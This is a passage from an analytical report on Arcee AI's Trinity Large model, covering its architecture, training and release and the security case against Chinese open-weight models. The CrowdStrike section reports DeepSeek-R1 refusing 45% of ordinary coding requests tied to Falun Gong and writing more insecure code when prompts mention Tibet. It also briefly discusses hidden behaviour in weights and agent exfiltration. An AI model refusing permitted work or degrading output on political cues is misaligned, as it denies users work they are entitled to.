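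The evidence of political slant is solid but limited in scope. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions and found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, about as many as R1-0528, but with only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Such a slant would be a serious problem for a news service with Chinese readers, but a business that processes invoices in English would probably never notice it. CAISI did not test Kimi K2 Thinking for hijacking or jailbreaks, so its results add nothing to the security argument.

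These tests had a political purpose. They responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which goes well beyond what CAISI measured. In September 2025 CAISI reported that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But CAISI has also published results that help the Chinese side. By May 2026 it found the new DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's measurements seem more trustworthy than politicians' statements about them.

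### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

Some direct evidence supports the fear of insecure code. CrowdStrike (2025), an American security company, tested the original weights of DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's app or service. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks, in areas such as databases and encryption, and added irrelevant details to the instructions, for example that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. They used 121 versions of the instructions, including one with no added details, and sent each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second language model graded the answers for security flaws. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in 85 answers that a person also graded.

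With no added details, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. A Western open model scored 16% on the same measure, according to the security publication Lawfare, so R1 was roughly as safe as its competitors in ordinary use. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, or 68 of 250 answers, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. CrowdStrike reports that the rate rose by at most 50%, so the Tibet example is near the top of the range and the typical increase must have been smaller.

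R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Its reasoning sometimes described the group as sensitive and set out a detailed plan for the code before the model declined. The researchers were not using DeepSeek's servers, so a filter there could not have caused the refusals. A company running R1 privately would get the same refusals.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to respect the party's positions taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected its code. If so, the test found a side effect of censorship, not a back door. Those most at risk would be people whose instructions mention politically sensitive topics, such as a human rights group building a website. R1 was an old model by the time Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking,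 and CrowdStrike's published results do not cover Qwen, GLM or Kimi.

CrowdStrike's researchers also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and it often showed even stronger biases than R1. Evidently, an American base model can pick up a Chinese model's slant by training on its answers. Atkins told Lambert that Arcee had gathered logs of open models working in coding tools, and described how hard it is to combine post-training data from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models. If Arcee used such text for Trinity, training the model in the United States would not completely remove that risk.

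### Running Chinese weights at home

Much of the worry about Chinese AI concerns services such as DeepSeek's app, which sends users' text to DeepSeek. Downloaded weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves, and the company that downloads them chooses the software and machines that run them. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. Companies without suitable hardware can rent the model from an American host such as NVIDIA.

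For a chatbot or a document summariser, this almost completely answers the fear of data reaching China. Agents are harder to protect because a model with a browser and a company's passwords can send information outside the company, either on an attacker's instructions or, in principle, because of behavior hidden in its training. Restricting the agent's access reduces the danger, and a careful company would do that with an American model too. Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported a deliberately hidden behavior in Chinese weights, though no test can rule one out.

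An open licence removes part of the fear of losing a supplier, because users can keep running a model they have already downloaded. Arcee AI's company page advertises every model it ships as "permanent and portable", but a copy of Qwen3.5 downloaded under Apache 2.0 is just as permanent.

Even a model that can be kept permanently goes out of date. Lambert said in the interview that Trinity Large would not be very relevant in a year at the current pace of progress. Most customers therefore need somebody to keep publishing new models, which no licence obliges a developer to do. This is a reason to have several suppliers, whatever their country, since Arcee had run short of models when Meta, the American supplier, withdrew.

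### American products built on Chinese models

Several American companies with far more money than Arcee used the same models. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on their knowledge of programming, how efficiently they ran and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor then trained the model further on a large dataset that was mostly code, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that resembled its users' work. The finished model solved 73.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Multilingual, a bug-fixing test in several programming languages. Cursor considered this score comparable to those of the best systems available.

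eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed the model's origin only after users spotted references to Kimi. Cursor's vice-president Lee Robinson said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model. The investor Tom Tunguz called the choice of Kimi practical rather than ideological, since the best open model happened to be Chinese.

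Composer 2 is a strong counterexample to one of Arcee's reasons. Atkins had argued that software that keeps learning requires control of the whole training process. He also told Lambert that knowing which data was used late in a model's main training helps developers decide what to teach it next. Cursor had no part in Kimi's original training, yet it carried out every later stage successfully with only the weights.

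NVIDIA has gone further by using Chinese models in products that may control machines. It built a model for robots and self-driving cars on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (NVIDIA, 2025), and a larger successor on Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* reports that, after extra training, the successor averaged 70 on self-driving tests, compared with 48 for the Qwen model it started from. NVIDIA's documentation for Nemotron 3 Nano, one of its own language models, also includes the words "Improved using Qwen".

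Arcee has also used Chinese models. While it was moving to AFM-4.5B, it released GLM-4-32B-Base-32K, a version of a Zhipu AI model. In August 2026, Arcee announced that its paid service would offer DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models alongside Trinity.

These companies evidently consider the risk acceptable, and they are well placed to judge it. They also have staff who can test a model thoroughly and retrain it, whom a hospital or a small bank may lack. A buyer whose rules forbid Chinese models cannot follow their example. Cursor may soon stop using Chinese models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a later report on Composer 2.5, says that the company is training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware.

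On this evidence, the general security case for avoiding Chinese weights was weak, apart from DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking. The commercial case was better, because some customers would not or could not use Chinese models and there were few American alternatives. A company that satisfied those customers would have little competition, though nobody had shown how large that market was.

### Twenty million dollars

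Arcee bet most of its money on this market. In the blog post that introduced Trinity Large, which Interconnects quotes, the company put the cost of the whole effort at $20 million. This covered six months of computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models, presumably AFM-4.5B and the three Trinity models. In April 2026 VentureBeat gave $20 million as the cost of a single 33-day training run. If Arcee's account is correct, that run must have cost less, because the $20 million also paid for staff and the smaller models.

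Reports also differ on how much of Arcee's money this was. The Decoder wrote that the company had spent half its venture capital. McQuade told Lambert that it had committed 65% or 70% of its capital, and Fortune gave the same range. These fractions are probably based on different totals. In December 2025 VentureBeat reported that Arcee had raised $29.5 million, and $20 million is 68% of that, which fits McQuade's figure. $20 million would be half only if Arcee had raised about $40 million.

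The investment announced in July 2025, whose size Arcee did not disclose, may account for the difference. VentureBeat's total of $29.5 million includes $24 million from a 2024 funding round, which leaves only $5.5 million for everything else. That would be a small sum for a round with seven named investors, so the total may well leave out the July investment.

McQuade said that Arcee also essentially abandoned revenue while it trained Trinity, because it could not train its own models and customise models for clients at the same time. The 13 people working on the models every day were the same people who would otherwise have done the client work. Arcee planned to return to selling customised models afterwards, this time with its own as the starting point. If Trinity Large had failed, the company would have had about a third of its capital left and very few customers. In January 2026, with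 the model nearly ready for release, Arcee's leaders told Lambert that their next task was to raise more money.

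## How Trinity Large was built

Arcee could afford its main cluster of chips for just over 30 days, and it wanted to release a model in January 2026. Much of Trinity Large's design follows from those two limits. In *Trinity Large*, the blog post that introduced the model that month, the company admitted it had started with no guarantee that the modelling, data or training would work.

Choosing a design took about two months. Lucas Atkins told Interconnects that the team looked for published methods it could trust because another laboratory had used them, a reputable group had proposed them or the paper included thorough tests. Arcee then tried its design on Trinity Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model that took about 45 days to train on 512 chips. It trained the smaller Nano mainly because it had computing time to spare. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe all three models in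 *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. They work for Arcee; Prime Intellect, which managed the chips; and DatologyAI, which prepared the data.

### From token to prediction

Trinity Large represents each token as a list of 3,072 numbers, which 60 layers revise in turn. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for each of the 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token.

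To process long texts more efficiently, Arcee gave Trinity Large 45 local layers and 15 global ones. A global layer processes each token using all the earlier ones, while a local layer uses only those within a window of 4,096 tokens. For each layer, the model has to keep a record in memory of every earlier token the layer may still use. With a text of 262,144 tokens, 60 global layers would need about 15.7 million records, while Trinity Large needs about 4.1 million.

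The design also made it easier to extend the model to long texts. Arcee did most of the training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, then lengthened them to about 256,000 and let only the global layers attend to text further back. On a test of retrieving one of several items hidden in a long text, the model scored 0.994 out of 1 at that length. It scored 0.976 at twice that length, which was not used in training, but only 0.42 at a million tokens. Finding a hidden item is much easier than reasoning about a whole document, so these scores show only that the model can retrieve information from distant text.

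The feed-forward stage is where the experts come in. The first six layers are dense, which means that a single large block processes every token. Each of the other 54 layers has 256 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. A small component called the router handles the choice:

1. It gives each of the 256 experts a score between 0 and 1 for the current token.
2. It adds to each score a bias, a number that belongs to the expert and is the same for all tokens.
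3. It picks the four experts with the highest totals.
4. The layer adds up the outputs of those four, weighted by their original scores without the bias, and the output of the shared expert.

The bias lets the training software make the router pick an expert more or less often without changing how much that expert contributes once picked. Suppose one expert scores 0.60 with a bias of −0.05 and another scores 0.57 with no bias. The second ranks higher, at 0.57 to 0.55, but if the router picks both, the first still has the larger weight.

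### Counting the parameters

Each expert has three grids of 3,072 by 3,072 weights, or about 28.3 million. Each of the 54 layers has 256 routed experts, so the routed experts have about 391 billion weights in total, nearly the whole model. The other figures in the table follow from the dimensions Sirovatka and colleagues give, assuming the model uses separate sets of weights to read tokens in and to write them out.

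| Part of the model | Weights in total | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (256 in each of 54 layers, 4 used) | 391.4 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Shared experts (1 in each of 54 layers) | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Attention (60 layers) | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Dense blocks (6 layers) | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Token tables | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Total | about 399 billion | about 13 billion |

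Two percentages describe how sparse the model is. The router sends each token to 4 of 256 experts, or 1.56%. Every token also passes through the attention layers, the shared experts and the dense blocks, so in total it uses about 13 billion of the model's 400 billion weights, or 3.25%. VentureBeat confused the two percentages when it reported that "only 1.56% (13B parameters)" were active at any time. At 1.56%, the model would use about 6 billion weights per token and need about half as much computation to run.

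Trinity Large is unusually sparse by either measure. DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2 use 8 experts out of 256, GLM-4.5 uses 8 out of 160, and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models uses 8 out of 128. Of the models Arcee AI lists for comparison, only Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is sparser, with 1 out of 128. Arcee chose this design for speed and says Trinity Large runs two to three times as fast as models of similar size on the same hardware, but the design also had a disadvantage that appeared as soon as training began.

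### The experts collapse

A mixture-of-experts model needs to spread tokens fairly evenly among its experts. An expert that receives few tokens learns little, which makes the router even less likely to pick it, and it may end up as what VentureBeat calls "dead weight". In Trinity Large, an even share for each expert is one token in 64. A training step covered up to 134 million tokens, so that share was up to about 2.1 million tokens per layer.

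The first runs looked healthy until about a trillion tokens, when experts would "start to go crazy", as Atkins put it. The load became more and more uneven until some experts collapsed, and the training error and test scores stopped improving. The engineers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, and made two adjustments to the parts of the model that keep its internal numbers in a stable range. Each change helped for a time before the same failure returned.

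The team then looked at the balancing rule, which came from DeepSeek and which Arcee had used for Mini and Nano. After every step, this rule compares the number of tokens an expert received, n, with the average for its layer, n̄. It then changes the expert's bias by a fixed amount, γ:

change in bias = γ × sign(n̄ − n)

The sign is +1 for an underused expert and −1 for an overused one, so an expert 1% over its share gets the same correction as one 200% over. Sirovatka and colleagues suspect that this was one cause of the instability, because the bias can never settle. If the ideal bias lies between two values that the rule can reach, the bias keeps jumping from one side to the other. The combined size of these jumps grows with the square root of the number of experts, so it is about 1.4 times as large with Trinity Large's 256 experts as with Mini's 128.

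### SMEBU

Arcee's replacement has the unwieldy name Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates, or SMEBU. It makes a small correction for a small imbalance and a larger one for a larger imbalance, up to a limit. After each training step, the software does the following for every expert:

1. It measures the imbalance as a share of the average load: v = (n̄ − n) / n̄.
2. It converts this into a correction: Δb = λ × tanh(κ × v). The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and +1.
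3. It subtracts the average correction of all the experts in the layer, so that the biases do not all drift in the same direction.
4. It blends the result with earlier corrections, m = β × m + (1 − β) × Δb, and adds m to the bias.

Arcee set κ to 2, λ to 0.0005 and β to 0.5. For an expert with 1% too many tokens, v is −0.01, and the second step lowers the bias by about 0.00001. For an expert with 200% too many, v is −2 and the bias falls by about 0.0005, which is the most the formula allows. For an expert that receives no tokens, v is 1 and the bias rises by about 0.00048. These are the corrections before the last two steps average and blend them.

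Arcee uses the limit because a version without one evened out the load quickly but became unstable later in training. The blending, known as momentum, reduces the jumping back and forth. With β at 0.5, a correction that keeps the same direction eventually reaches full strength, while one that reverses at every step shrinks to a third of its size.

### Six changes at once

SMEBU sounds like a neat solution to the problem, but the evidence that it solved it is thin. Arcee had tested it only briefly and at very small scale, and time was running out. The engineers therefore introduced it together with five other changes:

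- They switched most of the arithmetic from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers, which is slower but more precise.
- They added a small penalty for sending too many tokens from the same text to the same experts.
- They increased the number of dense layers from three to six.
- They stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents that happened to share a training sequence.
- They added z-loss, a penalty that keeps the model's output scores from growing too large.

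After the changes, the load stayed balanced and the error fell smoothly to the end of the run. Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time to test the changes separately and cannot attribute the success to any one of them. The Decoder reported that the old balancing rule was the root cause of the collapse, citing the technical report, which presents this only as a hypothesis.

Mini and Nano finished training without trouble under almost the same rule. DeepSeek used the rule for DeepSeek-V3, which has as many experts as Trinity Large but uses eight per token instead of four. So neither the rule nor the number of experts is enough to cause a collapse. The rule may still be a bad fit for a model this sparse, but only a run with SMEBU and none of the other changes could show that.

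At least one of the six, the z-loss penalty, can probably be ruled out, because the model had already been training without a collapse before the penalty took effect. A bug had initially set its weight to zero. The engineers switched it on in the middle of the run, when the output scores kept growing, and had to use a hundredth of the planned weight because larger values destabilized training.

The extra dense layers also explain why Arcee announced a model of 420 billion parameters in December but released one of 400 billion in January. A layer with experts has about 7.3 billion weights in its feed-forward stage, while a dense layer has about 0.1 billion. Replacing three expert layers with dense ones therefore removes about 21.5 billion weights, close to the 20 billion difference.

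Arcee made another change during the run. Its software had been feeding documents into training in order, so a very long document could fill several consecutive batches and pull the model towards its subject. Before the last phase, the engineers added a buffer that holds thousands of documents and draws pieces at random. Step-to-step variation in error fell by a factor of 2.4. The data changed at the same time, which makes the comparison less reliable, but a small separate experiment also showed a clear improvement.

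### What the model read

DatologyAI assembled a collection of 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, and Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion of them. The collection has three phases, and the later ones have better material and more mathematics, code and science. It covers 14 languages besides English, including Mandarin, Arabic and Hindi.

Arcee had to finalize the model's vocabulary before the multilingual text was ready, which made it less efficient for some languages. It encodes English and French compactly, but a Korean token covers only 1.26 characters on average, compared with 1.72 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so the same Korean text needs over a third more tokens.

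More than 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens are synthetic. About 6.5 trillion of these come from web pages that a language model rewrote, another trillion or so are in languages other than English, and about 800 billion are code. Arcee AI's December manifesto gave 10 trillion synthetic tokens and 10 trillion from the web, and DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* repeats roughly that split. But DatologyAI's case study on Arcee gives just over 8 trillion and 12 trillion. The lower synthetic figure is more credible because the technical report breaks it down by type. The Decoder counted all 8 trillion among the 17 trillion tokens that Arcee used, but if Arcee drew evenly from the collection, it trained the model on about 7 trillion synthetic tokens.

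Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Hugging Face, call synthetic data a standard component of language model training. DatologyAI selects good documents and has a model rephrase them, for instance by turning an article into questions and answers or by writing it more like a textbook. The facts should then come from the original page, and the model should change only how they are presented, though a careless rewrite can still introduce errors.

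DatologyAI tested BeyondWeb, an earlier version of the method, in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). It trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. A model trained on a mixture containing 40% rewritten text averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for one trained only on lightly filtered web text. The mixed-data model matched the web-only model's final score after about 23 billion tokens. These gains are impressive, but DatologyAI sells this service, and its largest test models were about a fiftieth the size of Trinity Large.

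#### Which models did the rewriting?

The origin of the model's data is one of its selling points, so it matters which models generated the synthetic part. Neither the technical report nor DatologyAI's case study names them. In a post on X, reproduced on another site, DatologyAI said it had used only public sources and "zero closed-model APIs" for Trinity Large. That would rule out the paid services of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not a downloaded model such as Qwen.

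The BeyondWeb paper suggests that DatologyAI did not need a Chinese model to rewrite text. The researchers had four models rewrite the same kind of text: Ai2's OLMo 2, Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a model from Mistral. They then trained a new model on each result. The new models scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, compared with 45.5% without synthetic text. The one trained on OLMo 2's text scored highest, although OLMo 2 was the weakest of the four on general benchmarks. A rewriter with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 8 billion. Since a small American model is good enough for the job, DatologyAI could easily have avoided Chinese ones, but it is not known whether it did.

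Even less is known about the copyright status of the training data. Neither company's account of the data describes a filter for copyrighted text, and text from "public sources" can still be protected, because web pages that anyone can read are usually under copyright. Arcee wrote in the manifesto that an American data pipeline offers "legal certainty", but a buyer cannot tell from the pipeline's location whether copyright holders gave permission.

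### Chips, time and computation

Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of NVIDIA's B300 chips, which had just come onto the market. Atkins told VentureBeat that training on the previous generation of chips would have taken two to three months, and that competitors would have moved on to new models by then. Arcee believes this was the largest publicly known training run on B300s at the time.

Using the B300 chip early caused problems. Chips failed repeatedly until new firmware reduced the failures, and the data centre once took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Early test versions of PyTorch, the software underneath Arcee's training code, did not fully support the B300, and later ones ran more slowly, so the engineers had to search for a version that worked well. They also set up an alarm that went off if no training step finished for three minutes.

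The run took 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours (2,048 chips × 33 days × 24 hours). As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For 13 billion active weights and 17 trillion tokens, that gives about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would have needed about 30 times as many, which Arcee could not have afforded on its budget of $20 million for the whole project.

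On these figures, the cluster processed about 6 million tokens a second, and each chip performed roughly 230 trillion operations a second. Atkins knew Arcee was not getting the most out of the machines and told Lambert he found this a little frightening.

The whole project used more than 1.6 million chip-hours, because Arcee's figure of 33 days leaves out the extension to long texts and all post-training. DatologyAI also used up to 2,048 older H100 chips to write the synthetic data. It is unclear whether the 33 days include the failed attempts at the start, which Atkins said took up the first ten days. The main run took about two days per trillion tokens, so at that speed ten days was enough to train on several trillion. If the 33 days exclude the failed attempts, those add about half a million chip-hours.

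### The base model against GLM-4.5

When Arcee began work on Trinity Large in July 2025, it needed a fixed target to match and chose the base model of GLM-4.5, which Zhipu AI had released that month. That target was still current when Trinity Large came out in January 2026, because Zhipu AI had built its next two versions, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, by further post-training the same base model.

Sirovatka and colleagues conclude that Trinity Large's base model is "competitive" with GLM-4.5's. Trinity's scored 82.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and 66.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. It scored 88.6% on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. Its weakest result was 43.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing would give about 25%. Arcee ran these tests itself. In its blog post, the company went further, saying that the model could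 "match and exceed" other open base models in many areas.

If the two models are really about equal, Trinity Large is a considerable success for a first attempt, since it uses only about two fifths as many weights per token as GLM-4.5. According to the technical report, it is also four times as sparse, but Arcee's own routing figures, 1.56% for Trinity Large and 5% for GLM-4.5, give a factor of 3.2.

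A good base model still needs post-training, but Arcee had used most of its cluster time for the main training and could give the January version, Trinity-Large-Preview, only light post-training. Zhipu AI then raised the target in February by releasing the much larger GLM-5.

### The debt to Chinese research

All five Chinese companies that led in open models in early 2026 contributed to Trinity Large, and DeepSeek contributed the most. Arcee took from DeepSeek the combination of many routed experts with a shared one, the use of a bias to balance the routed experts, the penalty for imbalance within a text, and most of the rules for splitting text into tokens. SMEBU modifies DeepSeek's bias method. Five people wrote the paper that introduced that method, and four of them also signed DeepSeek's V3 report.

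Arcee uses a form of gated attention published by Alibaba's Qwen team. It multiplies the attention stage's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so the model can reduce parts of it. The Qwen researchers found that this improved test results and handling of long texts, and it also seems to prevent sudden jumps in the training error. Arcee increased its batch size partway through the run based on a paper from MiniMax. Zhipu AI supplied the target and, with Moonshot, evidence for one of the techniques that keep attention stable. Arcee also used a way of rescaling the numbers in each layer that comes partly from Pangu Ultra, a model that Huawei trained on its own chips.

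Moonshot's main contribution was to show that a very large model could be trained with Muon, a newer optimiser. An optimiser is the procedure that determines how each weight changes after a training step. Most developers use one called AdamW, but Arcee used Muon for most of the model because it allows a model to learn more from the same number of tokens and copes better with very large batches. Muon, which Moonshot did not invent, became popular among hobbyists and researchers who compete to train a small model as fast as possible, and Arcee adapted its code from a Microsoft project. Arcee couldn't afford to test Muon on a very large model first, but Moonshot had just used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Atkins said this gave Arcee enough confidence, even though nobody had trained a second Kimi with AdamW for comparison. Lambert remarked that Ai2 would have wanted serious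 evidence before taking such a risk.

Few large language models, if any, draw all their ideas from one country. Trinity Large's pattern of local and global layers follows work at the Canadian company Cohere, and some of the long documents came from Ai2 and Hugging Face. DeepSeek and the others build on the transformer and on modern mixtures of experts, both of which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

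Arcee's phrase "trained end to end in America" is meaningful for the weights, because an American company trained them from scratch with American partners and no Chinese developer ever had a chance to alter them. A published formula for balancing experts cannot introduce a political slant or a hidden behaviour. Those would have to come from the training text, so the unnamed models behind the synthetic data matter more than the debt to DeepSeek. Part of the January version's post-training data also came from "stronger teacher models" that the technical report does not name.

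Trinity Large is much weaker as a claim to technical independence. Arcee had neither the time nor the money to test the main ideas at full size, so it relied on published results from companies that had, most of them Chinese. If those companies stopped publishing, a company of Arcee's size would find its next model harder to design. Chinese models had the kind of influence on Trinity Large that Lambert wanted American models to have on research.

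McQuade said some of Arcee's customers refused to use "Chinese-based architectures". Taken literally, that could also exclude Trinity Large, depending on whether its use of DeepSeek's arrangement of experts counts. Presumably these customers object to weights trained by a Chinese company, and Arcee can satisfy them on that point.

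## The release of April 2026 and how Arcee presented it

Arcee first made Trinity Large available in late January 2026 as Trinity-Large-Preview, two months before the release it considered official. The preview was an instruct model, meaning it followed instructions but answered without first writing out reasoning steps. Arcee was already training a reasoning version. In its January post, it said this version was very intelligent but needed more training to justify the extra tokens it used, so the simpler model came out first.

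Preview had very little post-training. Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, lists 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning, about 0.1% of the 17 trillion tokens in the main training. Arcee's cluster could process that much in about an hour at the speed of the main run. A short round of reinforcement learning followed. Many of the coding examples were complete recordings of an agent's work, including its edits, tool calls and test results, so that Preview could learn to run and correct its code as well as write it.

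Preview scored a modest 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 24.4% on AIME25, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition for American high-school students. In its January post, Arcee compared Preview with only one model, Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released nearly ten months earlier to a poor reception. Preview was slightly ahead on MMLU and AIME25, but 6.5 points behind on GPQA Diamond and 5.3 behind on MMLU-Pro. Arcee had roughly caught up with the last Llama model in the same month that Moonshot released the much stronger Kimi K2.5.

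The lack of reasoning steps probably explains most of the weak mathematics score, since competition problems need long calculations. Trinity-Large-Thinking, built on the same base model, scored 96.3% on AIME25 in April.

Arcee recommended Preview for creative writing, role-play and voice assistants. It had also trained the model to work inside coding agents such as OpenCode and Cline, but told users to expect "rough edges" there. VentureBeat reported that some early users found Preview poor at multi-step instructions and "underwhelming" as an agent. A commenter on Hacker News, a programming forum, tested it on 25 tasks that require an agent to query a database. Preview solved 17, while a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of Trinity's size, solved 23. This was one person's small test, but it fits the other complaints.

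### The post-training of Thinking

Arcee spent the next two months on further post-training. Atkins wrote that the team had improved and scaled up both the supervised training and the reinforcement learning to suit a model of this size. Arcee used 1,152 NVIDIA H100 chips, which are older than the B300s used in the main run and about half as fast. If all of them ran nonstop for two months, they provided about 1.7 million chip-hours, roughly as many as the main run. Thinking's post-training therefore used at most about half as much computing as the main run, and probably a good deal less.

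Arcee's model card lists the training material as recordings of tool use, multi-step agent tasks and chains of reasoning. On agent tasks, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made throughout a successful attempt, including which tool to call and when to stop. Neither the card nor the launch post gives the number of examples or tasks, or explains how Arcee scored the attempts.

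Arcee presented Thinking as the finished product, though it promised further improvements. The Decoder, however, reported that Arcee called the current version preliminary and that post-training "ran shorter than planned" for lack of computing time. It attributed the second point to the technical report, which dates from February and was describing Preview. Readers could easily have blamed Thinking's weaknesses on the earlier model's rushed post-training.

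Trinity-Large-Thinking also requires an agent program to keep the model's reasoning from earlier steps, which the program might otherwise delete to save space. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the program has to send it the whole conversation again at every step. In one of Arcee's examples, a user wants a flight from San Francisco to New York next Tuesday for under $300. The model reasons that it must work out the date, search for flights and filter them by price, then calls a search tool. If the program deletes that reasoning, the model gets the search results back without its plan for using them.

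If earlier reasoning is removed from the conversation, simple tasks may still succeed, according to the model card, but in complicated ones the model can produce malformed tool calls, such as a call written inside its reasoning, where the program does not look for one. vLLM's *arcee-ai/Trinity-Large-Thinking*, a guide to running the model, also recommends keeping the reasoning when an agent loses coherence after using a tool. Developers who run out of space should remove whole early turns instead of stripping the reasoning from recent ones. Keeping the reasoning makes the text longer at every step, which adds to the cost of long tasks.

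Arcee also borrowed two formats from Chinese models. Developers have to set vLLM to read Thinking's reasoning in the format of DeepSeek-R1 and its tool calls in the format of Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's coding model. Preview used a different format for tool calls. Borrowing these formats is convenient because existing software can already read them, but it does not show that Arcee trained Thinking on text from those models.

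### What Arcee released and what it kept

With the April release, people could download four versions of Trinity Large:

| Version | Released | Training |
|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | January 2026 | First 10 trillion tokens, no instruction data |
| Base | January 2026 | All 17 trillion tokens |
| Preview | January 2026 | Base plus light post-training, no reasoning steps |
| Thinking | 1 April 2026 | Base plus longer post-training for reasoning and agents |

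TrueBase is mainly for researchers. Many developers mix instructions and answers into the later part of a base model's training, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from ordinary text. They also lower the learning rate towards the end. Arcee saved TrueBase before it did either. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the model card, recommends it for experiments and as a starting point for other people's post-training. At Interconnects, Nathan Lambert praised Arcee for releasing "true base models".

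An auditor can test how TrueBase behaves before anyone has trained it to be helpful, but cannot trace a bias to the documents that caused it, because Arcee did not publish them. VentureBeat was therefore too generous when it wrote in January that TrueBase would allow "authentic audits" in highly regulated industries.

Arcee withheld the full training code and the data for both the main training and the post-training. The technical report explains the method in detail, but nobody could rebuild the model from it. Trinity therefore fails the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, although VentureBeat called it open source. The model's size and release date fit the ATOM Project's plan, but Lambert's original proposal in 2025 was for a fully open model.

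In April, VentureBeat reported that "tremendous effort" had gone into excluding copyrighted books and material with unclear licences from the training data, a claim that would interest corporate lawyers. Neither Arcee's nor DatologyAI's account of the data supports this, and customers cannot check it without the data itself.

Trinity-Large-Thinking takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and vLLM's default setup for running it uses eight NVIDIA H200 chips. People who didn't want to host the model themselves could use it through Arcee for $0.90 per million output tokens, about 96% less than Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6.

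Atkins also promised to keep Preview free on OpenRouter, on less hardware than before, because many users were fond of it. It stayed free for two months. OpenRouter's *Trinity Large Preview* shows that no provider has offered the free version since 30 May 2026. The weights are still on Hugging Face, so users who depend on Preview can run it themselves or pay somebody else to, which would not be possible with a closed model.

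### The licence

Articles from April that list Trinity's licence as Apache 2.0 were correct at the time. The model cards for Thinking and Preview now list OpenMDW-1.1, because Arcee AI changed the terms for both new and existing models, including the compressed versions. The Apache 2.0 grant was irrevocable, so anyone who downloaded Thinking in April can still use it under that licence.

It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, so a licence that covers only copyright and patents might omit other rights in them. The new licence, OpenMDW-1.1, should reassure a company's lawyers on this point because, as Dolan explained, it also covers database rights and trade secrets. NVIDIA plans to use OpenMDW-1.1 for future models in several of its open families, including Nemotron, so a buyer choosing between those models and Arcee's will not need to compare licences.

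### The strongest open model outside China

Atkins's main claim was that Trinity-Large-Thinking was the strongest open model ever released outside China "on many axes", a careful wording that allows for others on which it was not. Atkins did not list the axes.

Arcee's published results do little to support even this version. The model card compares Thinking with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and three Chinese models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. It includes no competing open model from outside China, so readers cannot use it to check the claim. VentureBeat did compare Thinking with American open models, and both OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model and Google's Gemma 4, which had come out that same week, scored higher on GPQA Diamond.

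Arcee was less careful in the model card, which claims "state-of-the-art agentic performance" and cites a score of 94.7% on a test of customer service for a telephone company. In a table further down the card, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both score higher on that test.

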